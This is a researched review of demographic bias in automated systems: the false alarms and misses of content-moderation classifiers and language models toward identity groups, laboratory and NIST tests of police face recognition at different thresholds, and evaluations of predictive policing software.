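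Hartmann and colleagues then compared errors on text about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people, and women. The services were especially likely to flag harmless text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Hateful text about disabled people often went undetected, as did attacks on Asian and Latino people, particularly with Microsoft's service. The most extreme result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged sentences were harmless.

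The audit recorded which groups each text mentions, but not who wrote it. People often write about their own group, so if a service over-flags the word "gay", gay users probably lose more harmless posts than other users do. The audit can't show how many more.

### Swapping one word

Hartmann and colleagues also ran paired tests in which they replaced each of 34 identity terms with a term for a dominant group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian". They used 25,738 short template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain.

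Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score at every service. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Amazon's service had the largest gaps for terms referring to Muslims and Jews, but these disappeared in sentences that were already hateful. OpenAI's had the smallest gaps overall. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score compared with "white", and there was little sign that "Asian" raised it. This fits the high miss rates for attacks on those two groups, because a system that relies on identity terms will miss abuse when the term doesn't raise the score.

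A small gap doesn't prove that a service treats a term neutrally, because the comparison term has its own associations. Across the five services, "Being Black is fun" averaged 0.31 and "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33, while "Being Asian is fun" averaged only 0.21. Some swaps also changed more than the group, such as replacing "Arabic" with "Christian" and "latina" with "white woman".

Google's service may have raised false alarms because it detected sensitive topics, which is a simpler explanation than prejudice. The service scores text for abuse and also for topics such as "religion and belief", "health" and "finance". Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among the categories they considered relevant to each dataset, and their list of Google's hate speech categories includes those three. If they counted those topic scores, the service would have appeared to flag harmless sentences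 about Judaism or disability as hateful when it had only identified the subject. Words that contributed strongly to its false alarms included "hindu", "mormon" and "tax", which fits this explanation. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" also didn't produce the large gap the researchers had expected from Google's service, as would be expected if it was detecting topics, since both words are about religion.

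The researchers also read 928 of the false alarms and 1,086 of the misses. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15 to 27 percent of the false alarms at four services, but only 6 percent at Perspective. Amazon's service, for example, flagged a sentence reporting that Jews face more discrimination than any other religious group in the United States. Replies that criticised someone else's hate speech made up another 6 to 9 percent of false alarms. Implied hate was the largest or second-largest category of misses at every service.

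In their reading, the researchers also found mistakes in the test labels. They thought 13 percent of Perspective's supposed false alarms were hateful and 7 to 12 percent of the five services' misses were harmless. The exact error rates are therefore less reliable than the paired tests, which don't depend on labels.

### Seven systems and identical sentences

For a website that buys moderation, the choice of supplier makes a large difference. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to seven systems. Three were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Jigsaw. The other four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

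The researchers generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of 55 hostile phrases and, in most cases, a call to action. Every group therefore appeared in the same 7,668 sentences. The systems' average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For attacks on Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, and for attacks on "woke people" from 0.42 to 0.94. Across all the systems, attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and attacks based on race 0.79, compared with 0.56 for level of education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. The last two scores aren't necessarily failures, because many platforms' hate speech rules don't protect people for their hobbies or causes.

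The scores are not strictly comparable, because some express confidence that a text breaks a rule and others rate how hateful it is. Fasching and Lelkes therefore also used each system's outputs to estimate the score at which its classification changes. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.629. The general language models had no single threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o called almost any sentence with certain slurs hateful, however low they scored it.

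The systems' scores differed most clearly for friendly sentences that contained a slur, such as one that used the slur to name a group and said all its members are great people. For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan scored more than 0.99 on Mistral's service and 0.03 on OpenAI's. Either verdict could be right, depending on whether a platform's rules ban the word itself, praise for hate groups, or only hostility. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that the two researchers planned to compare the systems' verdicts with human ones. Without that comparison, the results don't show which system's standard users would prefer.

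### One score, two thresholds

The audits' figures can show how a difference in scores affects which posts are removed. Across the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Suppose a platform's classifier produces these scores and the platform uses one of the two thresholds estimated by Fasching and Lelkes.

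| Threshold for removal | "Being Muslim is fun" (0.42) | "Being Christian is fun" (0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Removed | Stays |
| 0.629 | Stays | Stays |

With the lower threshold, the platform removes every post consisting of the first sentence and none consisting of the second, although their scores differ by only 0.06. With the higher threshold, it treats them equally. In both cases, it applies the same threshold to everybody. The platform could also combine the thresholds, removing posts above 0.629 and sending those between 0.40 and 0.629 to a reviewer. The sentence about Muslims would then probably be allowed after a delay, while the other would not be delayed.

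Raising the threshold for flagging posts can still leave similar sentences treated differently. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open toxicity model, on two versions of a sentence about a man pointing a gun at a woman. The sentence scored 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim. A threshold of 0.629 flags both versions, while 0.70 flags only the one about the Muslim man. Any threshold will fall between the scores of some pairs, so the overall inequality depends on how many posts score close to it.

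### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Ghimire also ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the standard American English tweets. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005. Ghimire describes this as an 8.8-fold difference, but both scores are so low that the ratio makes the gap sound larger than it is. At almost every threshold, the model flagged a larger share of the tweets in African American English than of those in standard American English.

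The result agrees with the 2019 studies of tweets and has similar weaknesses. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and didn't match them for meaning. The software that identified the dialects counted a tweet consisting only of "Smh" (shaking my head) as African American English. Ghimire also tested only one older model, whose makers now recommend a successor.

USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes a study in which tweets by members of less represented gender groups received higher toxicity scores. For a follow-up, *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender-queer dialect bias*, the researchers wrote 109 sentence templates in which slurs against LGBTQIA+ people are not derogatory. These templates can test whether a classifier reacts to the slur or to how the writer uses it.

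### Language models that flag harmless comments

Offensive vocabulary only partly explains why general language models flag harmless comments. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o comments that human annotators had considered harmless. The model was more likely to flag comments containing offensive terms, but about half of those it wrongly flagged contained none. Among eleven models tested on Civil Comments, the commercial ones had lower false positive rates than the open ones, and larger models generally had lower rates than smaller ones from the same group.

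Short comments are hard to judge without context. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, called the comment "Yes you are." toxic. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what context a model assumes in such cases. For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, they proceeded as follows:

1. Collect harmless comments of fewer than ten words, with no offensive terms, that the model had flagged.
2. Ask the same model who most likely wrote each comment, and in what situation.
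3. Use software that measures similarity of meaning to check whether this imagined scenario is closer to a topic, such as politics or women, than the original comment was.
4. Subtract the share of scenarios that moved away from the topic from the share that moved towards it.

If 70 of 100 scenarios moved towards a topic and 30 moved away, the index is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. All three models tended to add politics to comments they had wrongly flagged. They brought in Republicans more than Democrats, and women more than men. The index for racial topics was slightly negative. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest associations, even though it made fewer false alarms than the other two.

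A model might add the same topics to comments it classifies as harmless, so Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with comments the models had correctly passed. Debate, conspiracy and politics were much more prominent in the scenarios for flagged comments. In a further experiment, putting a topic cue before a comment changed how often the models wrongly flagged it. This is better evidence that topics affect the models' decisions, because a scenario a model writes afterwards may have little to do with why it flagged the comment. The low index for race is also hard to interpret, because post-training may discourage models from mentioning race, as it seems to have done in Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments, without removing the association.

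More capable models still have trouble separating wording from intent. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had four models judge the same text by separate rules, one about offensive wording and another about hostile intent. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 judged intent correctly 91 percent of the time, mostly because few comments were hostile. It detected only 33 percent of the hostile comments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 25 percent. Under the rule about wording, both models flagged many mild, joking or quoted expressions that the rule allowed.

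On a dataset from OpenAI, the two models detected 90 and 80 percent of the text with hostile intent, so the size of the problem varies greatly with the material. Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from scores given by another language model, GPT-4.1, though a check on a sample found substantial agreement with human annotators. The experiment didn't compare social groups, but the models made the same two kinds of error as the commercial services in the 2024 audit, where those errors affected some groups more than others.

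### Systems that know who is speaking

Most of these tests gave the system a text without any information about its author. People use that information when they judge a reclaimed slur, and some newer models can use it too. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, tested models that accept images as well as text. Davidson, who had also led the 2019 comparison of five labelled datasets, created simulated social media posts and independently varied several features, including slurs and the author's apparent demographic group. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate each feature's effect separately. Davidson gave the models a hate speech policy, had them judge the posts, and compared their judgments with those of 1,854 people.

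The larger, more advanced models took context into account and agreed closely with the human participants. An earlier version of the work, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, describes how GPT-4o used the author's race when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke the policy. This is an advance on classifiers that treat a word the same way regardless of who uses it.

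Biases related to demographic groups and particular words remained, especially in smaller models. Some models reacted strongly to visual signs of identity. Davidson made the models more sensitive to context by changing the prompt, but no prompt made them ignore context completely. A platform that wanted to apply the same rule to every author therefore couldn't rely on an instruction to do so.

The experiment also shows a problem with paired tests. If a model allows a reclaimed slur from a Black author but removes the same post from a white author, a paired test records a racial gap, while Davidson's comparison may count it as agreement with human norms. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the gap is a bias depends on whether the author's identity changes the meaning of the post. It plausibly does for a reclaimed slur, but not for "being Muslim is fun".

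Agreement with the average participant is also a limited standard, because the annotator studies found disagreement and bias among annotators. Telling a model to judge as a member of a particular group may not help. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that giving models a demographic persona made them less confident but did not bring their ratings closer to human ones.

*AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) found that three leading models put more reasoning into the cases that took people longer to decide. A platform might use the amount of reasoning to choose which posts to send to a reviewer, but this wouldn't catch errors that a model makes quickly and confidently, which could include learned reactions to identity terms.

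### From test results to users' posts

An audit of a moderation service measures only part of what happens to a post. Large platforms use their own models, choose their own thresholds and send some posts to human reviewers, and outsiders can see little of this. Jigsaw advises against using its Perspective tool without human review. Reviewers may correct a classifier's false alarms, or may trust its score too much and uphold them.

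Human review doesn't always keep a harmless post from being removed. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* describes an Instagram post that showed slurs directed at LGBTQI+ people in Arab communities. The person who posted it was Arab and didn't intend to incite hatred. Meta removed the post, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, overturned the removal after about a year of debate.

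The figures that platforms commonly publish don't show how many removals were mistakes or whose posts they affected. Al Jazeera's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* reports that Meta removed 1.3 million hateful posts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, down from 5.8 million a year earlier, after it began to rely more on users' reports. TikTok said it had removed 96.3 percent of hate speech before anyone reported it. A total like Meta's can fall because the platform makes fewer mistakes, looks for less abuse, or has less abuse to find.

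The test collections also contain far more hate speech than an ordinary website does, so they understate the problem of false alarms. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 posts are hateful and that Perspective makes errors at the rates measured on Civil Comments. It would flag 791 of the 1,000 hateful posts and 3,267 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

Audit results can also go out of date without notice. Hartmann and colleagues recorded an OpenAI model called text-moderation-001, while Fasching and Lelkes tested a newer one, omni-moderation-latest. Differences between the two studies may partly reflect the change of model.

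A gap in outputs doesn't prove that training data caused it. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the services learned from text in which words such as "gay" appear mostly in abuse. This is plausible, because in the HateXplain data they used, 97 percent of sentences with terms for Muslims and 89 percent of those with terms for Jews were labeled hateful. But the researchers had no access to the services' training data, and the results for Google's service suggest that the choice of categories could produce a similar pattern. To establish the cause, someone would have to retrain a service on altered data, as other researchers have done with small open models, and only the companies that own these services can do that.

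## Laboratory tests of police face recognition

Testers of face recognition mostly avoid the disputes that auditors of content moderation had over which posts were hateful, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A laboratory that knows who is in every picture can count a system's errors and compare them between groups.

### How a face search works

In testers' terms, the probe is the image that police search with, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The gallery is the database they search, usually a collection of custody photographs. The faces with the highest similarity scores above the threshold form the candidate list, which an operator checks for the person in the probe.

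The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate. All candidates in these searches are wrong, but the rate counts searches, so a search that returns five wrong faces counts once.

When detectives search after a crime, a false positive can make someone in the gallery a suspect, while a false positive from a live camera can lead officers to stop a passer-by. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, which the next section discusses.

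### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

British police forces ran about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database held about 19 million custody photographs, and the searches used version 5.5 of an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested this version and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025).

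The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the ranks of police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, phone pictures, ordinary snapshots and selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the Asian, Black and white groups. To measure the hit rate, the testers added a portrait of each volunteer to the gallery and ran 3,513 searches with the other pictures. To measure false positives, they ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's portrait left out.

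Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Once the testers applied a threshold, false positive identification rates differed greatly between groups. The last five columns of the table give these rates.

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
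| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The figures reported in the press, 0.04, 4.0 and 5.5 percent, are for a threshold of 0.80. At that setting, in every 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery, about 0.4 would return a false candidate if the people were white, 40 if they were Asian and 55 if they were Black. The number is 99 for Black women and 4 for Black men, so nearly all the false positives among Black volunteers came from searches for women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties, at 52 per 1,000, than for those aged 42 or over, at 1 per 1,000.

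The rate for white volunteers is very uncertain. Its standard error is as large as the rate, which happens when all the false positives in a group come from one volunteer, and the rate is so low that there was probably only one false positive. The ratio of almost 100 between Black and white women therefore seems to depend on a single photograph, and could have been very different with other volunteers. The rate for Black women is still clearly higher. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, and even a rate two standard errors lower would be 4.7 percent.

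False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so who appears on the lists also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if searches followed national arrest figures. Black women would then be 1 percent of the people searched for but, at a threshold of 0.70, 9 percent of the top false candidates. White men would be 69 percent of the people searched for and 29 percent of the top false candidates. If searches were spread evenly over the six groups, Black women would be 37 percent of those candidates and white men 4 percent. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

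### How the threshold changes the gap

The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the ratio of Black women's false positive identification rate to white women's from about 100 to about five, but increases the difference between the two rates from 10 percentage points to 57. A police force could therefore lower the threshold and report a smaller ratio even though many more Black women would become false candidates. With no threshold, every search returns a full list, so the rate is 100 percent for everyone and there is no gap by either measure.

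It also disappears at 0.90, where the test produced no false positives, but the algorithm then misses more people who are in the gallery. The hit rate at 0.90 was also unequal, at 98 percent for Asian volunteers, 91 percent for white volunteers and 87 percent for Black volunteers. A missed match may benefit the person in the probe but harm the investigation and possibly a victim, so the two kinds of error don't simply cancel out.

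Setting a different threshold for each group, as Chouldechova considered for risk scores, is difficult in face recognition searches. According to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a search system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the probe image. NIST instead recommends a single threshold that keeps the false positive rate low even in the group where it is highest.

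### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces. The chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The council then ordered forces to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, according to the documents. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

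According to the documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Police forces said "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The fall from 56 to 14 percent doesn't show how many correct matches the police lost, because a potential match may be the wrong person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the hit rate only from 99 to 92 percent. If real searches behaved similarly, most of the candidates that disappeared were false. But the laboratory's photographs were clear and recent. A blurred image from a security camera may score low even against the right person, so the higher threshold could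 have removed many correct matches. The police would have to check how many of the lost candidates were correct, and the reported documents don't include that count.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. The Home Office summary gives a hit rate of over 99 percent at the police's operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large. The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances", but if the summary's hit rate comes from this test, those circumstances include the setting the police were using.

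### Tests of three other systems

The laboratory has used the same group of volunteers to test other police systems, so differences between the results mostly reflect the software. The table shows three of the four systems. The thresholds can't be compared because each company uses its own scale.

| System | Lowest listed threshold with no false positives | Hit rate there | A lower threshold | False positive rate there, Black women | False positive rate there, white women |
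|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec 5.5 | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| IDEMIA | 3052 | 100% | 2010 | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | 63 | 83.1% | 40 | 10.2% | 0.2% |

IDEMIA's algorithm is the planned replacement for Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that comparisons of two different people scored at most 3051, while comparisons of a person with their own portrait scored at least 3981, so any threshold between those scores produced no errors for any group. At a threshold of 2010, low enough to produce false matches, Black women still had the highest rate, about three times that of white women, but the differences by race and sex were not statistically significant.

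This is a real improvement, since both algorithms searched for the same faces in nearly identical galleries. However, the testers identified the perfect range after seeing the scores, and the photographs were good. A national gallery of 19 million images also gives each search about a hundred times as many chances of a high-scoring false match. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test says that the police will be able to consider changing the settings "as a matter of operational policy". The dispute of 2024 could therefore return if the algorithm finds fewer suspects in poor images than forces would like.

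Corsight Apollo 4 works with live cameras. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), published in March, the testers replayed video of the volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, generally ten times each. The gallery, which police call a watchlist in live use, again held 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system raised seven false alerts involving three people, none of them white. With so few errors, the difference between groups was not statistically significant, and the laboratory classified the system as equitable at that setting.

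That classification is weaker than it sounds, because the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the gap isn't statistically significant, and a test with few errors is less likely to show a significant gap. At thresholds of 50 and below, there were enough false alerts to compare groups, and the gap was significant. The false alert rate for Black women was 2.7 percent at 50, 5.0 percent at 45 and 10.2 percent at 40. For white women it was zero at 50 and 45, and 0.2 percent at 40. The gap probably persists at 55, but false alerts there are too rare to measure it with 401 people.

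The laboratory also considered how many people a gap would affect in practice. When the false positive rate is low, it is roughly proportional to the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, the 2.7 percent rate for Black women falls to 2.7 per 1,000 with a watchlist of 18,000 and about 0.3 per 1,000 with one of 1,800. National police guidance suggests keeping the rate below 1 per 1,000, so the laboratory called the setup with the larger watchlist inequitable and the one with the smaller watchlist equitable. A smaller watchlist produces fewer false alerts for everyone but leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged.

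The oldest of the four tests examined NEC's NeoFace system, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported no false alerts from live video at a threshold of 0.64 or higher. At the default of 0.60, the system produced false alerts for six or seven volunteers, depending on other settings, none of them white. At 0.56, it produced false alerts for 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 white volunteers, although white volunteers made 45 percent of the walks past the cameras and Black volunteers 29 percent. Lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.56 raised the hit rate from 79 to 94 percent.

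Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible. He also listed conditions the study had not covered, including poor-quality images and custody photographs taken years earlier. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Parliament that the test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". Across this test and three later ones with the same volunteers, all four systems produced more false positives for Black volunteers than for white ones when the threshold was low enough, though IDEMIA's gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

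### Results from NIST

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) evaluated 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million images. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100.

In NIST's current test of gallery searches, which it last described in December 2025, developers' algorithms search for 858,098 visa-style portraits in a gallery of 727,975 border photographs. NIST has no ethnicity data for these images, so it compares men and women born in four regions. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give 2 false positives per 1,000 searches for East European women. In one of its examples, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, which would be about 400 per 1,000. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

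Leading algorithms are now very accurate, and some developers have reduced the gaps between demographic groups since 2019. But NIST still finds that most algorithms produce more false positives for women and for African and Asian faces. A police force therefore can't infer that its own product is fair from general progress or from a good result for a newer version. The Police National Database used Cognitec 5.5 when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

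### Gallery composition and image quality

An unbalanced gallery can create unequal error rates or hide them. NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which false matches occur only within each sex. Suppose that a comparison of two different women has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, and a comparison of two different men a 1 in 10 million chance. The expected number of false matches per search is then:

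Women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2

Men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

Women have 25 times as many false matches as men, although they are a minority in the gallery. If the same algorithm searched a gallery with 50,000 people of each sex, the figures would be 0.5 for women and 0.005 for men, a ratio of 100.

The gallery's composition can't explain the gap in the British tests, because that gallery was balanced. Composition can explain only a small part of the 200-fold difference in NIST's example. The NIST gallery had 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, and dividing 200 by 3.4 still leaves a ratio of about 60.

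However, demographic composition affects how far the British results apply to the real database. If the database's photographs match the arrest figures that the laboratory used, it holds about 190,000 images of Black women and 2.5 million of white women. The test gallery had about 30,000 of each. By NIST's formula, false positives at the same threshold would be more frequent than in the test for both groups, and the ratio between the two groups' rates would be smaller. The formula doesn't apply to some algorithms because they adjust their scores to the gallery.

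Image quality mainly affects false negatives, in which an algorithm misses a true match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes how underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people, can cause these errors. Demographic gaps in false positives occur even with excellent portraits, and NIST adds that poor images may widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm. Bad photographs are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the laboratory results, although they could change the results on the street.

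Cognitec's algorithm gave higher scores to pairs of different Black women than to pairs of different white women. Whether this produces a visible gap depends on the threshold, but the difference in scores must come from how the developer built and trained the algorithm, or from the faces themselves.

### How much training data explains

NIST attributes gaps in false positives to developers who did not train their algorithms on diverse faces or train them to equalise false positive rates. These causes are separate, because a developer could collect a balanced set of faces and still train the algorithm only to maximise overall accuracy.

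The best evidence from commercial products is indirect. A summary of the 2019 study, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), reports that most algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but some developed in China had low rates. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have had high rates too. Their developers probably trained them on more East Asian faces, but may also have tuned the algorithms differently. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) includes a caution from Patrick Grother of NIST that the study did not examine cause and effect.

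Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, compared six algorithms, including two that did not learn from example faces. Those two, like the commercial ones, were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults, so training data can't have been the only cause of these differences. But when the researchers trained another algorithm only on one racial or age group, its accuracy for that group improved.

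Training a face recognition model on equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't necessarily make it equally accurate for each group. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 models on sets with different proportions of men and women. The gap in accuracy between men and women was smallest when the training set contained more images of men than of women, rather than equal numbers. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues found that training only on African faces produced less racial bias than training on a racially balanced set.

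These researchers measured accuracy on research datasets, not false positives in a police search, and nobody has published a similar experiment with the Cognitec algorithm. Still, the mix of training faces probably explains a substantial part of the racial gap, since that gap reversed for some algorithms developed in China. It explains less of the gap between the sexes. In the 2019 study, women had more false positives than men across algorithms and datasets, and training on equal numbers of men and women did not remove the difference in accuracy. Adding Black women's faces to the training set might therefore reduce their 9.9 percent rate, but not to the 0.4 percent for Black men.

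## Field trials, inspections and case records from policing

Laboratory tests of face recognition leave out the officers who choose whom to search for and decide what to do with a match. Studies of policing in practice include those decisions but are harder to interpret, because researchers often don't know who committed which crime. The strongest study of this kind is about crime forecasting.

### The Los Angeles trial

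Between 2011 and 2013, researchers and the Los Angeles Police Department tested the earthquake-based algorithm behind PredPol against the department's crime analysts. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, describes a single-blind, randomised trial in three police divisions. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map from either the algorithm or an analyst. Both maps marked 20 squares, each about 150 metres across, for officers to patrol when they had time. The officers didn't know whether the algorithm or an analyst had chosen the squares.

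Patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by an average of 7.4 percent per 1,000 minutes of patrol time, compared with patrols using the analysts' maps. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same experiment to study arrests and found no significant difference between the two conditions in the share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group.

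Across whole divisions, total arrests fell or stayed the same on days when officers used the algorithm. Inside the marked squares, officers made more arrests with the algorithm's maps than with the analysts' maps. But the algorithm's squares also had more crime, and after the researchers adjusted for this, arrests were lower or unchanged.

Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result. Random assignment gives some protection against this, because nobody could pick favorable days for the algorithm.

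### Why a null result doesn't show fairness

The trial compared the algorithm with existing practice, so it could detect only bias that the algorithm added or removed. Suppose Latino residents commit half the offences in a division, but skewed records lead analysts to send patrols mainly to Latino streets. As a result, 70 percent of the people arrested are Latino. An algorithm trained on the same records might also lead to arrests that are 70 percent Latino. The trial would correctly show no difference, although both shares would be 20 percentage points too high. To detect that error, researchers would need an independent measure of offending, like the drug survey in the Oakland study, or a third set of days on which officers patrolled places chosen in some other way.

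The number of Latino people arrested can also rise when their share of arrests stays the same. If officers make 60 arrests in the squares chosen by analysts and 100 in those chosen by the algorithm, and 70 percent of those arrested are Latino in both, the number of Latino people arrested rises from 42 to 70. Dividing arrests by the amount of crime in the squares would make the increase look smaller, but that adjustment relies on recorded crime, which may be skewed.

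A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In a hypothetical trial with 300 arrests in each condition, where about half of the arrests are of people from one group, the margin of error on the difference in that group's share between conditions would be about 8 percentage points. The trial would usually miss a gap of 3 or 4 points, which could affect many people if a large city used the software for years.

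The trial also couldn't show whether patrols create a feedback loop like the one in the urn model. The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so incidents that officers found on either kind of day could enter the records used to make both sets of maps. The trial was short and didn't target drug offences, for which a loop is more likely.

The result still counts against the claim that replacing an analyst with this algorithm immediately makes arrests much more unequal. It doesn't address the separate objection that software can make an unfair practice permanent or make it look objective.

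Independent tests of predictive policing software are rare. The Markup (2021), a technology news organisation, explains that the companies behind the software had not publicly released their raw data. Its reporters, working with Gizmodo, obtained 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 places and found that the software tended to direct police to neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. Their analysis shows where real forecasts fell, which the Oakland simulation could not. Unlike the Los Angeles trial, however, it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the pattern came from biased records and how much from differences in crime.

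### Records from periods of unlawful policing

Some police records come from periods when courts or investigators found that officers were breaking the law. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) call such records "dirty data", a term that covers records shaped by corrupt, racially biased or unlawful policing, including figures that police manipulated on purpose.

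Such records are difficult to clean. An arrest without legal grounds usually looks the same in a database as a lawful one, with a date, a place and an offence. Deleting the unlawful arrests would also not add the offences that officers missed elsewhere while they concentrated on one district.

The researchers looked for places that had used or developed predictive policing while under official investigation or court supervision for police misconduct. They found 13 and described three in detail. Schultz explains in *Predictive policing is tainted by 'dirty data,' study finds* (2019) that they chose places with both well-documented misconduct and an interest in forecasting software.

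The evidence is strongest for Chicago, where records from the period of misconduct went directly into the city's system for scoring individuals. In New Orleans, the researchers found an extremely high risk that a forecasting system had used or could use such records, but they couldn't confirm that it had. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office racially profiled Latino drivers. The public knew so little about the forecasting systems there that the researchers couldn't properly assess the risk.

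Richardson and colleagues did not run any of these systems or compare their outputs with those of a system trained on better records. Their cases show that developers could use tainted data, and in Chicago did use it, but the study did not measure how much that data changed the predictions. Because the researchers selected places with known misconduct, the cases also don't show how common the problem is among American police forces.

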